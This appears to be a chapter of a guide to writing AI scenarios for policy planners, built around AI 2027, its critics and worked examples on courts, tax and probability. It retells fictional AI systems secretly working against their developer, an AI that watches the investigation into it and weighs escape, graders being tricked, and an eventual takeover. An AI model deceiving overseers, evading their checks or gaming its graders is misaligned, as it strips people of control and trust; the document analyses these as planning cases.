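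Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he worked out the technical steps in his story by asking what people could do next with existing technology. He expected models that predicted text to lead to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves as they work, and then to groups of models that check one another's work. The method worked fairly well. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 19 of his 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 as totally correct.

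Writing a full story also raised questions that would not have come up in a list of forecasts. Once hundreds of millions of people in the story were talking to chatbots, Kokotajlo had to decide how a chatbot would answer when users asked whether it had feelings. He told Collier he had not thought of the question until then. He also described a constraint he missed when he had AI assistants play video games with their users in 2026. He included this because developers already knew how to train AI to play, but he had not worked out that processing the images would be very expensive and bring in little extra money.

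A story written this way can seem calm even when its trends lead to upheaval. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI was about 2029, and in his draft chapter on 2027, AI systems take over. He found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and never finished the chapter. He later noted that many readers who thought such AI was at least 20 years away had found the story up to 2026 about right. He thought they had accepted the trends without seeing what those trends would lead to.

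### The making of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used the same method for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds AI systems that are good at AI research and uses each one to build the next. *AI 2027* expresses the resulting speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, a week of research improves algorithms as much as three weeks would without AI.

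| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well but needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human programmers; 200,000 copies run at once | 4 |

Agent-3's copies do the work of 50,000 of the best programmers, each working 30 times faster than a person. Research goes only four times as fast, because coding is one part of it. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which surpasses every human AI researcher and secretly works against the company. In October someone leaks a memo about this, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system. In the *race* ending, they keep using it, and in 2030 an AI system kills nearly everyone. In the *slowdown* ending, people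 stay in control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period of AI 2027, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the whole draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first, without having aimed for it. They then wrote the slowdown ending from the same branching point because they also wanted a more hopeful outcome. It went through several drafts, and they found it harder because this time they knew where the story had to end. They do not recommend either path.

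Four of the authors wrote the content, and the fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote it in a livelier style. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The team also published supporting forecasts of computing power, when AI would outperform human programmers, how fast AI would progress after that, and what goals AI systems might acquire. They worked on the story and the forecasts together for months, revising each to fit the other. This makes the scenario more coherent, but the forecasts therefore do not independently confirm the story.

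The title *AI 2027* gives a misleading impression of when its authors expected AGI. They chose 2027 because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was about 2031, but they kept the date because 2027 was still roughly their mode, the single most likely year.

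The mode of a forecast can fall well before the median. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 per cent. AI 2027 first explained this in a footnote, then added a note to its front page in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

Their dates have since moved in both directions. In July 2025 they made their median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers a year and a half later. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had become earlier, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028.

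The authors' confidence also falls as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend straight trend lines. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. They think this could happen up to five times faster or slower, so the year it takes in the story could be anywhere from ten weeks to five years. For the events after October 2027, they compare themselves to someone predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They kept the detail anyway, and Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

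### From a bare event to an episode

*AI 2027* shows how to turn a bare event, such as "China steals Agent-2", into an episode. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders realise that they can probably steal OpenBrain's model weights only once, because the company will notice and tighten security, so they consider waiting for a better model. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials. The president decides against nationalising the company and only adds security requirements, which come too late to stop the theft. He then orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing to an isolated site that it began setting up in mid-2026.

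This level of detail lets readers check whether the event is feasible. The thieves copy about 3 terabytes from 25 servers, roughly 100 gigabytes from each, at no more than 1 gigabyte a second, so each piece takes about 100 seconds. If all the servers send at once, they use about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity, which someone might notice. If they send one after another, the transfer takes about 42 minutes, well within the two hours allowed in the scenario.

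The court service's planners can do the same for one quarter of their own scenario. Their first version is a bare event:

> April to June 2030. The courts let AI systems argue small claims.

Nobody could plan much from this. A fuller version gives the event a cause, an actor, a constraint and a response:

> The number of small claims has tripled since 2026 because drafting them has become cheap, and people now wait 14 months for a hearing. Hearings run long because most people have no lawyer. The justice minister wants AI systems to represent them, but the law allows only qualified lawyers to do so, and parliament has no time to change it before the autumn election. In May she uses an existing power to start a pilot of AI representation in six courts. Within weeks, debt-collection firms are filing as many claims as they can in those courts, and the lawyers' association asks a judge to stop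 the pilot.

| Part | In this episode | Question for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Three times as many claims and a 14-month wait | Does the trial shorten hearings faster than it attracts claims? |
| Actor | A minister facing an election | Will her successor keep the trial? |
| Constraint | Only qualified lawyers may represent clients | Does the judge accept the existing power as a legal basis? |
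| Response | Firms choose the six courts; lawyers sue | Do the courts limit claims from outside their area? |

The fuller version also exposes a gap in the earlier chapters. The minister can start in May 2030 only if someone already sells a system that courts will trust, so the planners go back to 2028 and add a private arbitration company that tests AI advocates on disputes between businesses. That company will also compete with the courts for small cases, so the planners have to lower the number of claims in 2029.

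Writers most easily forget the responses of actors whose thinking they find hard to imagine. A reader of *AI 2027* pointed out that Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could probably see the investigation into its own conduct, and asked why it lets the committee lock away its shared memory. One of the authors called this a good objection that he had considered before leaving the story unchanged. He said Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, the committee might act out of its sight, and trying to escape would be very risky. The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, and that OpenBrain could hardly prepare to lock away the memory in secret from the system guarding its network. The scenario could have avoided this problem by having OpenBrain give its cybersecurity to a different system in an earlier chapter.

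### What role-play adds

An author who invents the minister, the debt collectors and the lawyers may make them all reason alike. In a *tabletop exercise*, a different person plays each role, and players often do things the author would not have thought of.

*AI 2027* says on its front page that about 25 such exercises were run before publication, although the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says more than a dozen informed the scenario. The exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. It begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The exercise starts there because *AI 2027* treats this as the last point at which its story is anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, the scenario expects governments to consider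 extreme moves.

The results vary, but most exercises end with someone developing superintelligence. In some, governments pay little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few exercises end in a third world war. Planners can use these differences to find decisions that could change the outcome.

The frequency of each outcome is much weaker evidence. The players have come to an exercise about superintelligence, so a player in the role of president probably takes AI more seriously than a real president who also has a war and an election to deal with. Time is also compressed. If four hours cover a year of the story, a treaty that would take nine months to negotiate gets three hours, and nobody has to persuade a legislature. The rules also determine some results in advance. Every exercise begins with AI about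 to speed up research and a theft already committed, which helps explain why most reach superintelligence and all include cyberattacks.

*Intelligence Rising*, an older role-playing game in which teams play rival states and companies, has a longer record. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their co-authors reported facilitators' observations from 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to be destabilising. Notably, players kept reaching international agreements, but these often proved fragile. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are impressions from people who helped to design the game, not measurements.

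Writers should therefore use role-play before they finalize the draft. If three groups of players respond to the six-court trial by moving their claims to arbitration, that response is worth investigating, but the writers still need evidence about real firms before they include it in the story.

### The dispute over the timelines model

One of the supporting forecasts estimates when AI will outperform the best programmers at a leading company. It extends the trend in METR's time horizon, then adds time to account for differences between test tasks and real work. In some runs of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before.

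Peter Johnson, another commenter on *AI 2027*, objected that the result then hardly depends on what AI can do today. Suppose the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one takes 10 per cent less. The time needed for *n* doublings is

*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As *n* grows, this approaches 10*T* and never exceeds it. If *T* is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

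Johnson compared a starting horizon of four hours with one of 15 milliseconds. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 9 doublings from four hours and about 29 from 15 milliseconds. If each doubling took 4.5 months, the lower start would delay the result by seven and a half years. With the shrinking doubling times, the delay is only about 15 months. Johnson estimated that 40 to 45 per cent of the model's runs used shrinking doubling times, which is enough to largely determine the median.

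One of the forecast's authors replied that the starting point clearly did matter, since the medians in Johnson's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035. He also thought it reasonable for the most likely year to stay around 2027 or 2028, because he expected growth in investment and research staff to slow around 2029. He later accepted that the model behaves unreasonably when the starting horizon is very short and, after talking with Johnson, planned several changes.

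The forum writer titotal also objected to the accelerating curve in a longer critique of the model, published in June 2025. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project corrected a separate mistake in how it had generated the capabilities graph that illustrated the forecast. The corrected graph includes a path taken from the model itself.

The data can't confirm the assumption that the horizon becomes infinite after a fixed number of months. Doubling times did shorten, but perhaps only because of the temporary surge in reinforcement learning described earlier. Since the scenario's date came from Kokotajlo's judgement before the full model existed, the criticism weakens the case for the date more than the story itself. A planner could keep the sequence of events and move it to 2031.

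### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises predictions about AI, read a small part of the scenario in draft. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he calls the scenario effective fiction but poor forecasting. He objects that it describes no alternatives, gives no probabilities for its steps, and never explains how each AI system improves on the last. He makes up probabilities for the steps himself and multiplies them to get almost zero.

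He acknowledges in a footnote that *AI 2027* has two endings, but both share every event up to October 2027, so they differ mainly in one decision and its results. Neither shows slow progress, a Chinese lead or AI that turns out to be easy to control. AI Futures Project writes that it explored many other branches, and it offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario from others. That is a fair reply from a group that set out to describe one future in detail, but a ministry still cannot use *AI 2027* alone as a set of scenarios.

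Marcus is partly right about probabilities. AI 2027 has an appendix with probability distributions for when AI would outperform programmers, which Marcus praises, although he thinks it supports the story only weakly. Much of the story, including the theft of Agent-2, has no such numbers.

His charge that the scenario gives no causal mechanism goes too far. He dismisses "neuralese recurrence", the breakthrough behind Agent-3, as science fiction, but AI 2027 explains it in some detail. Today's models reason by writing words, each of which carries about 17 bits of information. With neuralese, a model would pass on its internal numbers instead, which could carry over 1,000 times as much. AI 2027 cites a 2024 Meta paper on a model that did this, suggests that leading companies had not adopted the technique because it slows training, and describes what might happen if they never do. The March 2027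 date for its arrival is a guess.

Marcus makes a stronger point about training data. Developers can generate endless checkable problems in mathematics and programming, but nobody can check an answer about how a 30 per cent tariff would affect the world economy. *AI 2027* assumes that models become good enough at judging such work to train on it. In METR's tests in November 2026, new models designed evaluations that were almost useful. This suggests that the assumption was not foolish, but does not show that it is true.

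### Writing backwards from a good outcome

*Backward chaining* starts from a chosen outcome and works back to the present, as normative scenarios do. Drexler calls his version conditional analysis. He assumes success and works out what it requires. He doesn't estimate the odds because he thinks people who can affect the outcome should weigh their options instead.

One of his outcomes is a world in which rival powers share the gains from AI instead of fighting for control. This requires leaders to see that they would gain little from taking more than their share. Suppose two equal powers have one unit of resources each, AI could multiply the total a thousandfold, and every doubling of resources is worth the same to them. An equal share would give each power 1,000 units, worth ln(1,000) = 6.9. A power that seized 90 per cent would have 1,800 units, worth 7.5. If a failed attempt would leave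 it with the one unit it has today, worth 0, the attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 92 per cent.

Even leaders who accept this will not share if they fear an attack, so Drexler continues the chain back to the present:

- Before the powers can share safely, each needs defences strong enough to make an attack pointless.
- Before they trust each other's defences, each has to verify that the other is not preparing to strike, using monitoring that protects other secrets.
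- Before leaders can agree to any of this in a crisis, analysts need to have prepared the plans, even while official policy is still to compete.

A government could start the last of these now, without predicting anything. But the chain doesn't show that anyone will take the other steps. Leaders who value strength over their rival more than wealth would reject the calculation, and Drexler himself writes that cooperation will not follow automatically.

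The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* also starts from futures its authors would welcome. It describes two worlds in 2035: one relies on powerful AI tools with little autonomy, and the other spreads technology widely and puts defence first. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who popularised the second approach, objects that *AI 2027* assumes too little improvement in defences.

Forward writing tends to miss outcomes that need long preparation, because at any moment somebody usually has a more urgent reason to do something else. It can also miss the most likely path. Suppose treaty talks have a 60 per cent chance of failing, and failure leads to one of three equally likely crises, so each of these paths has a 20 per cent chance. The talks have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, and success leads to the same calm sequence nine times out of ten, so that path has a 36 per cent chance. A writer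 who always picks the likelier next step will write about failed talks and a crisis.

Backward chaining tends to miss opposition and side effects, because the planner looks only for steps that lead to the goal. A planner working back from shorter waiting times, for example, would probably not notice that debt collectors might flood the six trial courts.

The court service can use both. Suppose it wants nobody to wait more than three months for a small-claims hearing by January 2032, and can achieve this only with AI advocates in every court. Parliament wants a year of trial results before it starts changing the law, which takes 18 months, and installing the advocates then takes another year. The trial must therefore begin by July 2028. In the forward scenario it begins in May 2030, 22 months too late. The planners can try to start it earlier, but if no AI system can argue a case reliably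 in 2028, they will need more judges or a later target.

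## Finding piecemeal and status-quo assumptions

A scenario can have dates, actors and causes and still leave most of the world as it was when the writer began. A *piecemeal scenario* changes one capability or sector and leaves out what the same cause would change elsewhere. It often comes from *status-quo anchoring*, which is treating today's institutions, costs or balance of power as fixed without arguing that they will last. Both are hard to spot because the mistake is an omission. For example, a scenario may show insurance companies operating as before without stating the assumption that they never bought the new software.

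### Drexler's warning

Eric Drexler argues in his essay "Incoherent AI scenarios are a threat" (*AI Prospects*, October 2024) that planners can't form a consistent strategy for a *hypercapable* world from scenarios that contradict themselves, and he warns that incoherence could be lethal. In a hypercapable world, people can use AI to solve a very wide range of problems and put the solutions to work quickly and at scale.

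Drexler's other essays suggest why the stakes might be so high. He thinks governments that misjudge their options risk pursuing obsolete goals, with strategies that treat the economy as zero-sum and rely on offensive military advantage. He also thinks piecemeal analysis hides opportunities, because some good outcomes need several developments at once.

*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024) applies this to weapons. Analysts often ask whether a technology favours attack or defence, and Drexler objects that this question tacitly assumes both get built on about the same scale. As an invented example, suppose a country faces 1,000 missiles, and stopping one costs three times as much as building one. A full defence then costs as much as 3,000 missiles, which looks hopeless. If AI and robots make production a hundred times cheaper, the same defence costs what 30 missiles cost today.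 But if the rival also uses cheap production to build 100,000 missiles, a full defence again costs what 3,000 missiles cost today.

Drexler proposes combining mass production of defences with verification that neither side is adding weapons. An analyst who studied only cheap production would predict a larger arms race, and one who studied only verification would still have to account for the first 1,000 missiles. The example supports his case for studying the two together, but it doesn't show that rival powers would accept the inspections.

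### Four errors and how to recognise them

Suppose a health ministry reads a scenario in which AI diagnoses patients better than specialists do by 2031. Waiting lists for diagnosis disappear, but insurers, medical schools and patients' lawyers behave as they did in 2026. Only one sector has changed, which a planner can spot because everything outside it looks the same as today. A system that can weigh symptoms, test results and a patient's history can probably also weigh the evidence in a negligence case, so hospitals may face many more well-argued complaints. A planner can find most omissions like this by describing the capability without naming the sector ("weighs mixed evidence and gives a reasoned judgement") and asking who else does that for a living.

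In other scenarios, one actor gains a capability that its rivals and defenders lack. That actor makes all the decisions, and everyone else is only a victim or an onlooker. Secrecy, a head start or a large stock of chips can create such a gap, but the writer has to name the cause and explain how long the gap lasts. Rivals and defenders would also respond before the gap became decisive. Drexler points out that if one power became confident of winning a race for AI dominance, a nuclear-armed rival might see a reason to strike first.

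Status-quo anchoring is easiest to spot where the writer mentions money. Suppose a translation agency charges £100 for a document and spends £60 producing it. If AI cuts the cost to £2, the profit rises from £40 to £98 only if the price stays at £100, as a careless writer might assume. But competitors can buy the same AI. If competition pushes the price down to £5 and customers order ten times as many documents, the agency earns £3 on each and £30 in total, down from £40. Its customers pay £50 for ten documents, half of what they used to pay for one, and eventually cut their translation budgets. The signs of this error are a falling cost next to a price, wage or budget that keeps its 2026 value, and "savings" with no mention of who receives them.

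A planner can also accept a premise and then doubt it again at every later step. Suppose the premise is that by 2030 AI can do everything a research chemist does at a computer, and the planner wants to know whether this would speed up the search for better batteries. She gives a 60 per cent chance that the AI understands the literature, 60 per cent that it designs sensible experiments and 60 per cent that it interprets the results correctly, and multiplies them to get 22 per cent. But research chemists do all three, so the premise already covers them. If she doubts the premise, she should lower the probability of the whole scenario once. She can still discount for things the premise leaves out, such as laboratory space or the time needed to build a battery factory. A phrase like "if the AI proves reliable enough", several pages after the planner has assumed a reliable AI, is usually a sign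 of this error.

### Buterin's objection to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin argued that *AI 2027* assumes offensive capabilities will advance while defences stay the same. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted Buterin's essay and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler had earlier considered progress in defence too. He assumed that someone would eventually build a dangerous, self-improving AI, but hoped that people would by then have superintelligent tools to detect and contain it.

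In the race ending of AI 2027, an AI system called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones hunt down the survivors. But AI 2027 also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin finds it implausible that people with such medicine would have no better protection against infection than they do today. He argues from the scenario's own premises that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can install air filters and virus sensors in buildings. He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure software, superintelligence must be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes.

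Buterin gives a rough calculation for disease. Better indoor air reduces transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a total of 18. He puts the range at 10 to 20, thinks much larger reductions are possible, and concludes that even measles would stop spreading. But one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a tenfold reduction would be too small and an 18-fold reduction only just enough.

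The figures also assume that the defences are everywhere. If they cover 90 per cent of transmission, the total falls by a factor of only

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/18) ≈ 6.7

Measles would keep spreading through the buildings without defences, just as the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating part of a job. Installing the defences in the last few buildings would therefore matter more than making the defences better.

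Kokotajlo replies that there is no contradiction. He imagines that in 2028 the leading AI companies buy, absorb or crush their competitors, so nearly all the new technology comes from AI systems that already serve the wrong goals. These systems would be unlikely to build defences that could stop them. He accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could block any particular form of attack, but fears that a rival six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months.

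A six-month lead matters more if progress accelerates, as Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If everyone's capabilities grow exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. With a doubling every four months, a six-month lead makes the leader 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable. If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio rises, reaching 64 once capabilities double every month. Progress in AI 2027 accelerates, so by Buterin's reasoning the second-strongest AI in that scenario would be far weaker than the strongest. His picture of two nearly equal sides fits steady exponential growth better.

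Other commenters raised points that apply to real plans as well as the story. Tom Davidson noted that both attackers and defenders need years to build physical infrastructure, so being six months behind in research might not decide the outcome. To catch an AI that avoids useful defensive work, he suggested asking human experts for the 50 best projects and checking whether the AI's own list leaves out a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would agree on what such an omission meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions caused by chatbots, and why nobody had built it beforehand. This is only one case, but it shows that a feasible defence may not be ready in time.

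Buterin's charge of contradiction fails because concentrated power would explain why strong technology and weak defences exist together. But Kokotajlo concedes that the race ending doesn't really discuss a merger, so readers couldn't examine that explanation. AI 2027 needs an episode in which the rivals disappear and regulators, shareholders and allied governments respond. Kokotajlo also agrees that real events would probably be messier than one clean strike.

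Buterin needs to supply a similar episode. Kokotajlo asked him for a few pages, running to about 2035, on who builds the defences and where events diverge from the original scenario. He predicted that Buterin would struggle, because perhaps nobody could build a trustworthy AI adviser before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's systems might already be undermining anyone who tried. The request is fair, because assuming that defences exist without saying who builds them is also piecemeal.

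### Business as usual

Shell's planners wrote out their business-as-usual scenario to show managers how many miracles it needed. The Centre for Future Generations goes further and claims that for AI "there is no business-as-usual scenario". It argues that wider use of present systems alone could change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions. In the same paragraph, however, it makes the weaker claim that non-disruptive scenarios are "unlikely".

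Whether the stronger claim is true depends on what "business as usual" holds constant. It could mean that AI stops improving and nobody uses it more than they do now, but then firms would be ignoring tools that already save them money, which is hard to believe. It could also mean that AI stops improving but keeps spreading. Or it could mean that AI keeps improving at its usual rate, which would be one of the most disruptive possible futures, with time horizons doubling every three to seven months, depending on which trend holds.

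The Centre's own Plateau scenario tests the middle case. AI runs short of good training data, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investment dries up. In the ending *A bright winter*, doctors check AI diagnoses, writers work with AI tools instead of losing their jobs to them, and most people have time to adapt. By 2029 many people regard AI as just another tool. Cybercrime has risen, but large firms and essential services have coped. Despite these changes, this future comes close to what most officials mean by business as usual, and many ministries could get through it with the plans they have today.

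Plateau also gives a good reason for continuity. The largest training runs keep growing in 2026 despite the downturn because developers had already paid for the data centres and begun building them. *A bright winter* covers its crash less completely. AI shares collapse and start-ups fold, but the writers don't follow the losses to banks or pension savings, or mention the idle chips. A glut of cheap computing would help the new start-ups that appear in 2028 and give that recovery a cause.

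*A Medium Scenario* (2025) describes three kinds of scenario that are useful for checking a whole set for this problem. AI has little effect in a low scenario, has large effects without reaching superintelligence in a medium one, and becomes superintelligent in a high one, bringing utopia, dystopia or extinction. A planner who prepares only for business as usual and superintelligence has no plan for a medium scenario, where an existing ministry would still be running but its workload might have tripled.

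### Why the status quo deserves a hearing

Institutions do persist, and often for good reasons. Laws take time to change, people who benefit from a rule defend it, and many organisations have outlived several technologies that were expected to make them obsolete. If parliament took about 18 months over each of its last ten changes to court procedure, that record is better evidence of how long the next one will take than a story in which it takes three months. Narayanan and Kapoor can call AI both transformative and normal because they expect this kind of friction to set the pace of change.

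Marcus uses the recent past in the same way. In 2025, he pointed out that generative AI had had only modest effects on jobs and measured productivity, and that *AI 2027* cited no studies of productivity when it compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. This is a good objection to a forecast of mass unemployment next year, but a weaker one to a forecast for 2031, because the modest effects came from systems that could do only parts of most jobs.

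A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, is a better starting point than a vivid story, but choosing what to count is difficult. A forecaster can assume that either the *level* of something or its *rate of change* will stay the same, and for AI these assumptions soon lead to very different forecasts.

Good forecasters faced this choice in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the second half of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The tournament asked experts and *superforecasters* (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments) about AI, climate and other subjects. In 2025 the institute compared the early answers with events. Three of the AI questions each asked for the best score an AI would get on a standard test by mid-2025. Another asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International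 Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Question | Probability experts gave to what happened | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The superforecasters, who are known for starting from base rates, did worse than the experts on all four questions. They expected the Olympiad gold in about 2035, while the experts expected it in about 2030.

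These four results should not count as separate failures, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They made the opposite mistake on some other technologies, overestimating progress in making hydrogen with electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Both technologies require financing and building large plants.

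The record also covers only test scores. None of the four questions was about whether a law would change or a profession would shrink, so the results don't refute the view that institutions move slowly. They do suggest different defaults for different parts of a scenario. A writer should assume by default that the recent trend in AI capabilities continues, and should explain what causes any plateau. Laws, buildings and public bodies can be assumed to last by default, provided the writer checks what the new capabilities would do to them.

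### Changing everything without a mechanism

Writers who avoid status-quo assumptions can make the opposite mistake and change everything at once. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* sketches how rival powers might turn from an arms race to shared security. Preparatory studies come first, then mounting uncertainty forces a reassessment, and verified defences spread until the balance is stable. At the decisive moment, Drexler writes, "Urgency overcomes institutional friction and bureaucratic routines." He doesn't say when this happens, which government moves first or what event makes the matter urgent. The sketch conveys the outcome he hopes for, but a planner can't use it to work out what would prevent that outcome.

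In an online discussion of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, one reader complained, based on a single essay, that Drexler's metaphors "fail to explain anything mechanistically". That is unfair to his work on verified software but fairer to his strategic writing. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* admires his work, but it too lists questions on which he has little to say, including which effects would come first, where the path branches and how a hypercapable world could go badly wrong.

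A scenario that includes rapid institutional reform needs to explain how the reform happens, just as it would for a new machine. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce major challenges much faster than human institutions can normally handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. If so, an unchanged law may be the most realistic part of a scenario. The writer then has to show the strain it causes. For instance, officials might stop enforcing the law, or companies might settle a question that parliament never addressed.

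### Checking a short scenario

The author of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* recalls that once he understood how economies work, much science fiction began to feel hollow, because the imagined worlds made too little sense "off-screen". Planners can look for the same weakness on purpose:

1. List everything in the scenario that is the same as today. Include what the writer never mentions, such as prices, wages, budgets, laws and the tools that other people have.
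2. For each item, ask what in the scenario would put pressure on it.
3. Demand a reason why it holds anyway. A law with a known timetable, a long building period or a powerful defender is a reason. "It has always been like this" counts only if it has survived similar pressure before.
4. If there is no reason, change the item and trace what follows.
5. For everything that does change, ask who builds it, who pays and who has to permit it.

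Here is an invented scenario to try this on:

> In 2031, criminals use AI agents to forge invoices that no inspector can tell from real ones, and sales-tax fraud has tripled since 2026. The tax authority has 4,000 inspectors, who each check 200 businesses a year. Accountants do a client's books in a tenth of the time and earn record profits. Officials have postponed a trial of AI checking because they doubt that AI can read invoices reliably. The minister asks parliament for 2,000 more inspectors.

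| What stays as it was in 2026 | Is there a reason? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The sales tax | Yes: replacing a major tax takes years, and the government depends on the revenue | Keep it |
| 200 checks per inspector | No: AI could compare records and choose whom to inspect | Raise the number |
| AI that can't read invoices | Not the one given, since criminals' AI already forges them perfectly | Find a better reason or drop it |
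| Accountants' fees | No: every accountant can buy the same AI | Lower them |
| The criminals' methods | No: they would adapt to any new check | Add their response |

The officials have a better reason for caution than the one they gave. A forger can fail nine times out of ten and still make money, but a tax authority that wrongly accused one honest business in a hundred would face a flood of appeals. The planners can therefore assume that AI selects the suspicious cases and that a person still signs every penalty.

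The number of checks per inspector decides whether the minister's request makes sense. At 200 each, 4,000 inspectors carry out 800,000 checks a year, and another 2,000 inspectors would add 400,000. If AI lets each inspector check three times as many businesses, the existing staff can carry out 2.4 million. A revised version might read:

> In 2031, accountants' fees are half what they were in 2026, so most small firms keep full records. Since 2029 the tax authority's AI has compared the records of buyers and sellers, and inspectors visit the businesses it selects. Crude forgeries no longer work, so criminals trade real goods between real companies at false prices, which is harder to prove. The law still requires an inspector to sign each penalty, and nearly every accused business uses AI to write an appeal. Appeals take two years, and the minister is asking parliament for 300 more tax judges.

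## Judging how likely a detailed scenario is

The revised tax scenario is more coherent than the first draft, but it is still very unlikely to come true as written. All of its claims, from the level of accountants' fees to the length of tax appeals, would have to hold at once. A planner who predicted only that tax appeals will take two years or longer in 2031 would be much more likely to be right, because that prediction is true in every future that matches the scenario and in many others.

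The *conjunction rule* states this generally: two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

To find the probability of a longer chain, the planner multiplies together the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. If each of ten steps is 80 per cent likely on that basis, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

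| Chance of each step, given those before | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A scenario that contradicts itself cannot come true, so removing a contradiction can make it more likely, as can replacing a poor assumption with a better one. But adding a detail without changing anything else never makes a scenario more likely, however well the detail explains the rest.

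Suppose ten steps in a scenario are each 80 per cent likely when considered separately. The chance that all ten happen could be as high as 80 per cent if one common cause decides them all, or as low as zero if some combinations of steps rule out others. Anyone who multiplies probabilities to dismiss a scenario, as Marcus did with *AI 2027*, therefore has to estimate how likely each step would be if the earlier ones had already happened.

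A low product for one scenario also doesn't make its outcome unlikely, because the outcome may have other causes. The number of court hearings might double because AI makes claims cheaper to draft, because a recession leaves more bills unpaid, or because a new law creates more grounds to sue. If each of these has a 15 per cent chance of happening and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.85³, or 39 per cent. Showing that one of them is far-fetched would remove only part of that 39 per cent.

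### The likeliest steps can give an early date

A writer who always chooses the most likely next step can also predict a date that is much too early. Suppose a health service can let AI prescribe medicines only after five stages: a working system, a clinical trial, approval, new liability rules and installation. Each stage has a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking three, regardless of how long the others take.

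Each of the five stages has a 60 per cent chance of lasting one year, so a writer who picks the likelier length every time ends the story in year 5. This is the *modal path*, the single most likely sequence, but its probability is only 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

| Stages that take three years | Finish | Number of possible paths | Chance of each path | Chance of this finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
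| 0 | Year 5 | 1 | 7.8% | 8% |
| 1 | Year 7 | 5 | 5.2% | 26% |
| 2 | Year 9 | 10 | 3.5% | 35% |
| 3 | Year 11 | 10 | 2.3% | 23% |
| 4 | Year 13 | 5 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 5 | Year 15 | 1 | 1.0% | 1% |

The chance of finishing by year 7 is 34 per cent and the chance of finishing by year 9 is 68 per cent, so the median finish is year 9. Year 9 is also the most likely finish because ten paths lead to it, although each is less than half as likely as the most likely single path.

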